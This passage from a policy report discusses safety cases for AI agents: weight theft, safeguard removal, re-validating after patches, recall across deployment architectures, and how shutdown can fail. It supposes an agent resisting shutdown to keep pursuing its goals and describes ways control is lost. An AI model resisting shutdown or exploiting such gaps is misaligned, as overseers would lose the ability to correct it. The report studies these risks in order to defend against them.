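The example gives little support for Claim C3. It cites the developer's procedures and the judgment that no outsider seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". Many criminals would like to remove them, so the judgment depends mainly on whether they can. The judgment is reasonable for a hosted assistant, because the filters run on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, C3 is false as soon as someone runs the model without the filters.

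Someone could also steal the weights. A foreign intelligence service may have no interest in helping beginners, but if it leaked the files, anyone could run the model without safeguards. Lee and colleagues give an example of a similar argument with separate claims that nobody will steal the weights and that nobody will modify the system so that it can cause serious harm. Separate claims are better because each needs its own evidence, such as a security audit for the first and access records for the second.

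The evidence for C3 covers only actors outside the developer, although employees have more access than anyone else. A developer may also weaken its own safeguards for ordinary commercial reasons. Many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic plans to refine the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. If the change also lets a few more harmful requests through, C3 could stop being true. The developer can find out whether this has happened only by testing the new classifier.

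Safeguards may also differ between customers. A safety case for Fable 5 alone would not cover an attacker who steals the login of a partner with access to the less restricted Mythos 5.

### Keeping the case valid after a patch

The evidence in a safety case describes the system the developer tested, and every patch changes that system. If the developer retrains a filter, the time the red team took to get past the old one may no longer apply. A patch can also cause new problems, as when Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of Claude's work.

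Not every change affects the same evidence:

| Change | Evidence to check again |
|---|---|
| Retraining a filter | How long the red team needs to get past the safeguards |
| Replacing the weights | The red team's times and the tests of what the model can do |
| Adding a tool | Whether there are new routes to harm, and how fast they could lead to harm |
| Relaxing identity checks | How much time an account ban costs an attacker |

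*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after release as a question for further research. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods and found that at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring of the system in use.

They propose a pattern for systems that keep changing, which they call continuous evolution. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", with four kinds of support:

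1. The developer followed a formal procedure for making the change and can roll it back.
2. Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
3. Measurements from the running system, called safety performance indicators, stay within limits set in advance. One could be the share of harmful requests that get through the filters.
4. A record shows that someone checked and approved the updated safety case.

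Each piece of evidence also needs a date and a link to earlier versions, so that nobody relies on a test of an old version by mistake.

Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 shows what the second and third kinds of support would involve. The new classifier's success against the reported technique is weak evidence that it stops other techniques, so a full comparison would repeat the earlier red-team tests on the new version. The developer would also track how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

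Comparing an update with the previous version can miss a decline in the safeguards if the test is too small to detect it. Small declines can also add up. Suppose a test can detect only drops of at least three percentage points, and each of ten updates makes the safeguards one point worse. Every update passes, but the safeguards end up ten points worse than at the start. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the one it originally approved, and test whether any decline is smaller than a stated margin. As Lonkar's calculation showed, this can take thousands of test cases.

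A developer that patches every day releases about 30 versions a month and can't repeat a months-long red-team exercise for each one. Clymer and colleagues therefore include daily patching in the exercise, so the evidence covers the whole process of finding and patching jailbreaks. A routine patch then doesn't need a new safety case as long as it resembles the patches made during the exercise, but a new base model or tool still does.

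The organisation that wrote the safety case does not control every update. The government pilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If OpenAI changes or retires the model, the 2.8% figure was measured on a system that no longer exists, and the government has to repeat the comparison. Lee and colleagues warn that such changes can come without notice. Pinning a version prevents some of them but also slows fixes.

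In an emergency, a developer can't finish a new safety case before it acts, so it could decide in advance which corrections it may make immediately. Restricting access needs little new evidence about misuse, though the developer should check whether anyone depends on the service for their safety. A rollback restores a version that already has safety evidence, but attackers may have found new jailbreaks for that version since the developer tested it. The developer should therefore test the old version against those jailbreaks before the rollback if there is time, or immediately afterwards if not.

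## What a safety case can claim for each architecture

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer promises to correct its hosted assistant within a month of finding that the risk is too high. It can promise this because it controls every copy. A developer that has published its weights can't make that promise, so it needs a different argument that the agent is safe enough.

### Arguments that rely on correction

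The provider of a hosted assistant can argue that it will find and fix faults before they do too much harm. Its logs should record when the first sign of each past fault appeared, when someone decided to act and when the faulty version answered its last request. Drills can cover emergencies that haven't happened yet, but they support only a modest claim. It would take about 300 drills without a failure to show that no more than about 1% of similar corrections would be late, and that is probably more than any company would run.

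The safety case also has to name someone who can order the correction. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how a typical AI company oversees its internal agents from developers' public documents. It identifies a named role with the authority to expand a deployment, by letting staff use a new model before its full audit, but none with the authority to restrict one. Companies may well have someone who can restrict deployments and not mention it, but an outsider can't assume they do.

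Someone also has to keep monitoring the model after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and incident investigations among the sources for its risk assessments. It says these assessments "may take place" after deployment, which is too weak a commitment to support a correction argument by itself.

The provider should also be careful about claiming that it can undo harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems could roll back their own state and even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment. The agent has to record which stored facts it relied on each time it acts, so that people can later work out which decisions a poisoned memory affected. Without such records, the provider can claim only that it would stop further harm.

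An enterprise provider can use the same argument if its customers cooperate. It needs to know how many customers have pinned each version, what the agents running on it can do, and how long those customers took to update after earlier warnings. It also needs a commitment from each customer, for example to install an urgent fix within ten days or lose access.

A developer that serves the model itself can enforce this deadline. If customers hold the weights, the developer has to rely on the contract and on proof from each customer that the new version is running. On an isolated network like the Pentagon's, the developer can't see which version is running, so the customer has to write that part of the safety case.

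### What an open-weight release has to rest on

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. It reviews an existing set of safety procedures to find those that assume the developer can control access, monitor use or roll back a release. Without those procedures, a developer can still argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that its safeguards will last, that it adds little to existing risks, or that society can cope with the harm.

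The strongest argument is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because this holds whoever has the model. But the developer has to show it for the most dangerous version anyone else could make. For a closed model, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only attackers who can send the model prompts. For an open model, or a hosted one that customers can fine-tune, it also covers attackers who can train the model further. In those cases, Meta trains the model in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. The same test would make sense for a model whose weights a customer holds.

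To assess hacking risk, Meta starts with simple challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower without running harder tests. Before an open release, it also tests the model after fine-tuning.

Such a result can go out of date because other people may find better ways to use or train the same weights. A hosted provider can then restrict the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower capability limit for open models. They leave the size of this safety margin to judgment and accept that developers may reach different conclusions about the same model.

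They also think the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. That barrier is getting lower. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple desktop computers. Fine-tuning it would take much more computing power, but as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result.

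Durable safeguards are harder to demonstrate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering the training data works better, but an agent with a search tool can look up what the filter removed. Researchers have also tried, so far only on a small scale, to confine certain abilities to parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the release.

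A developer can instead argue that its model adds little risk because similar ones are already available. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, people could already download DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which did about as well on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on such knowledge, but this doesn't show that the release added little risk, since OpenAI can monitor and withdraw the closed model.

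*Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy from the evaluator METR, applies similar reasoning to protecting weights from theft. It exempts models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market.

The trouble with this argument is that every developer can compare its model with the previous release, so small increases in risk compound, just as small declines in safeguards do. If five releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the total risk rises by 61%. Tse and colleagues want developers to review these cumulative increases periodically.

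The last argument is that society can absorb the harm. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a release is unacceptable when the model's abilities, the likely attackers and the conditions of use together create more risk than society can handle. Society's defences can reduce that risk. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. But the developer doesn't control these defences, and evidence about how well they work may count against a release. Few owners of outdated Ollama servers installed fixes within a year, which weakens the case for publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws.

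A developer can release a model in stages to give defenders time to prepare. Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights last. But the staging didn't make the model's safeguards harder to remove.

### How Meta moved from a hosted to an open model

A risk rating for a hosted model doesn't automatically apply to an open-weight version. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the model's remaining risk as moderate or lower, but only as a chat interface within Meta's own assistant, with safeguards. Without safeguards, Meta could not rule out a high chemical or biological risk for either this model or the original Muse Spark.

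In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark. Meta gave the model additional safety training and said the model met the company's thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. Publishing the report first would have been safer, because Meta can't take the weights back if outsiders find a serious mistake in the report.

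Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's newer and more advanced model, Muse Wonder, remains closed for security and performance reasons. Meta therefore seems to accept that some models are suitable for hosting but not for open release.

### Blockchain agents and limits set in advance

A safety case for a blockchain-based agent should list every contract the agent depends on and who can pause or upgrade each one. Outsiders can check much of this on the blockchain, so it may be better evidence than a hosted provider's word. If someone can upgrade the contracts, the developer can use a correction argument. The developer should then run drills to measure how quickly the key holders respond, and add the full delay of any timelock to the correction time.

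If nobody can change a contract, the safety case has to rest on limits written into it before launch. Wherever a stop command might fail, *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law and governance of stopping AI agents, recommends permissions that restrict an agent in advance and outside controls that work without its cooperation. A contract could cap daily spending, pay only approved recipients, or accept no new deposits after a certain date.

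The evidence for such limits is the contract's code, preferably with a mathematical proof that the limits always hold. A mistake in a limit would be as permanent as any other fault, so the contract should never hold more money than its users can afford to lose. If the agent's model runs on an ordinary server, the operator can still use a correction argument for the model.

### An example with 10,000 copies

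This example uses the exposure formula from the start of the report to compare the architectures, and all its numbers are assumptions. An agent has 10,000 active copies when someone discovers a fault, and the comparison covers the next 90 days. A copy means an account for the hosted assistant, and an agent that relies on the faulty contract for the blockchain.

The hosted provider fixes every copy after one day. In the enterprise deployment, 60% of copies get the fix after one day, and the other 40%, which customers have pinned, get it after 30 days. On users' own machines, 20% of copies never get it, and the number of faulty copies among the rest halves every 30 days. Nobody can change the blockchain contract.

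For the local agents, the exposure is

$$E = 2{,}000 \times 90 + 8{,}000\int_0^{90}2^{-t/30}\,dt \approx 483{,}000$$

copy-days. The results are:

| Architecture | Exposure in copy-days | Faulty copies after 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hosted | 10,000 | 0 |
| Enterprise | 126,000 | 0 |
| Local | 483,000 | 3,000 |
| Unchangeable contract | 900,000 | 10,000 |

The pinned copies account for 95% of the enterprise exposure. If those customers moved after ten days instead of 30, the total would fall to 46,000. Getting them to move sooner would reduce exposure far more than fixing the other copies in an hour instead of a day.

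The local figure is probably optimistic because it assumes that 70% of users update within 90 days, whereas the Ollama scans found far lower rates over a year. The blockchain figure applies only to contracts that nobody can upgrade. If a developer could prepare a fix in one day and put it through a two-day timelock, the exposure would be 30,000 copy-days, less than for the enterprise deployment.

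### Making up for a slow fix

A slow fix is more acceptable if each faulty copy can do less damage. Suppose a faulty copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making a wrong payment, and no payment can exceed $1,000. If every wrong payment is for $1,000, the expected loss is $10,000 for the hosted assistant and $483,000 for the local agent.

Keeping the expected loss at $10,000 would require a payment limit of about $21 for the local agent, $79 for the enterprise agent and $11 for the unchangeable contract. An agent with such a low limit might be useless for booking flights but still able to pay for small online services.

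Carlucci and colleagues propose a similar trade-off for agents inside AI companies. An agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. If the model becomes more capable than its safeguards can handle, the company must improve the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.

A payment limit also has to be enforced outside the agent's own software, for example by the user's bank. Removing a tool helps only if the agent can't reinstall it.

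For a disaster, the chance that it happens even once matters more than the average loss. If each faulty copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing one, the overall chance is

$$P = 1-(1-10^{-6})^E$$

This gives 1% for the hosted assistant, 12% for the enterprise deployment, 38% for the local agent and 59% for the unchangeable contract. To get the local agent down to 1%, its developer would have to cut the daily chance per copy by a factor of about 48. It could use a less capable model or give the agent less access to dangerous equipment.

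These calculations assume that the copies that stay faulty are no more dangerous than the others. This is wrong for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants the fault will keep an old copy, and one copy may be enough to do the harm. For the worst misuse of open models, limiting the model's capabilities before release therefore matters much more than how quickly most people update.

### Keeping rollback and shutdown possible

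A company may control every copy of an agent and still be unable to roll it back safely. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such problems with an established method for analysing hazards. They listed dangerous conditions that could arise when an AI company uses a coding agent internally, then wrote rules for preventing each condition or recovering from it. One dangerous condition is a deployment that depends on the agent in ways that prevent safe rollback or shutdown. They propose three rules for it:

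1. The deployment architecture must never create such dependencies while the agent is operating.
2. If it does, the company must notice and restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the agent continues any work that affects safety.
3. If the problem has already caused harm, the company must stop or isolate the agent in another way, such as by cutting off its servers, network or credentials. It must then redesign the deployment before using it again.

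For example, suppose a new version of a hospital's scheduling agent saves appointments in a format the old version can't read, so the hospital can't return to the old version without losing appointments. Under the second rule, the agent would have to stop changing the schedule until staff had a tested way to convert the records. That would be inconvenient, but otherwise the hospital would be running a new and possibly faulty version that it couldn't safely roll back.

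A shutdown can also fail in less obvious ways. The failures Carlucci and colleagues list include programs that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, saved credentials that still work after someone has changed the agent's permissions, and shutdown commands that need the agent's cooperation. A company should check for these in its drills.

Even a working shutdown can come too late. According to the public documents Carlucci and colleagues used, people review suspicious activity about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. The researchers want companies to slow the agent down or hold back its output if it acts faster than the people overseeing it can respond.

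An agent might also try to prevent its own shutdown, since staying on is useful for almost any goal. *The Law of Stop* describes a response in which the agent's main goal would be to shut itself down. Its restrictions would keep it from doing so, and it would do useful work as a second choice. If it became able to break its restrictions, it would turn itself off. The developer would have to be sure that training had given the agent this goal, so an outside switch would still be necessary.

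When many agents work together, a control that works at first may stop working later. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives the example of agents that organise deliveries. At first the agents need new routes, so a supervisor can stop deliveries to a region by restricting routing. Once they can reuse saved plans, the restriction has less effect. Before that happens, the supervisor should set up and test another control, such as a gate that holds back vehicles bound for the region unless they have current permission, so that deliveries elsewhere can continue.

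Open weights and unchangeable contracts break the first rule from the day of release, and nobody can restore control as the second rule requires. But Carlucci and colleagues wrote the rules for agents that a company runs internally. Applying them to every published model would effectively ban open weights.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about how often agents get out of control, but they overlook that the developer of an open-weight agent can't roll back everyone's copy if the agent starts ignoring instructions to stop.

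### Whether recall should be a condition of deployment

Requiring every agent to be recallable could give a few companies and governments a lot of power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that relying on an absolute power to act kindly has historically not led to safe outcomes. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can use a provider's control to cut off a model worldwide in an evening.

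However, an organisation that runs an agent can recall it even if the developer can't. A hospital that runs an open-weight agent on its own servers can keep a list of its copies, subscribe to security warnings and test its own off switch. The law could require the hospital to do this without giving anyone else access. These measures would work for organisations that want to be safe, but not for a criminal who has downloaded the same model.

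Another reply is to require recall only for the most dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing open-release decisions on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks in context. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Most open models would be unaffected. In 2024, when models were much less capable than they are now, a US government report concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary.

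This compromise doesn't fully answer Zuckerberg's concern, because the most powerful models would stay with a few companies and someone would have to decide who counts as a verified user. His objection seems like a convincing reason not to require recall for every agent. It is weaker for an agent that could cause a disaster, because attackers could keep copies along with everyone else.

The ability to recall an agent can also create false confidence. Suppose the fault in the 10,000-copy example had gone unnoticed for 60 days, adding 600,000 copy-days of exposure to every architecture. The hosted total would rise from 10,000 to 610,000 copy-days, which is more than the local agent's 483,000 without the delay. The local total would rise to 1,083,000, so hosting would reduce exposure by less than half, compared with 98% without the delay.

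Recall still prevents 473,000 copy-days of exposure in both cases, so it is worth keeping even when detection is slow. But developers who expect to fix problems later might test less before release, and staff may stop checking an agent that has worked well for months. A safety case should therefore support its claims about detection and correction separately.

Developers can measure detection by planting faults and recording how many their staff find, and how quickly. Some AI companies already do something similar by telling an agent to sabotage software and checking whether their monitors detect it. The results may be too favourable, because real faults can be of a kind that nobody thought to plant. Models are also getting better at recognising tests.

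A developer could decide whether an agent needs to be recallable by asking how much harm a serious fault would do if nobody could ever fix it. If that harm would be acceptable, recall isn't necessary. An agent that only drafts letters would probably pass this test, as would a contract that never holds more than a few hundred dollars, but an agent that controls hospital equipment would not. Before anyone deploys such an agent, its developer or operator should have to show that they can stop every copy and that someone would notice a serious fault in time.
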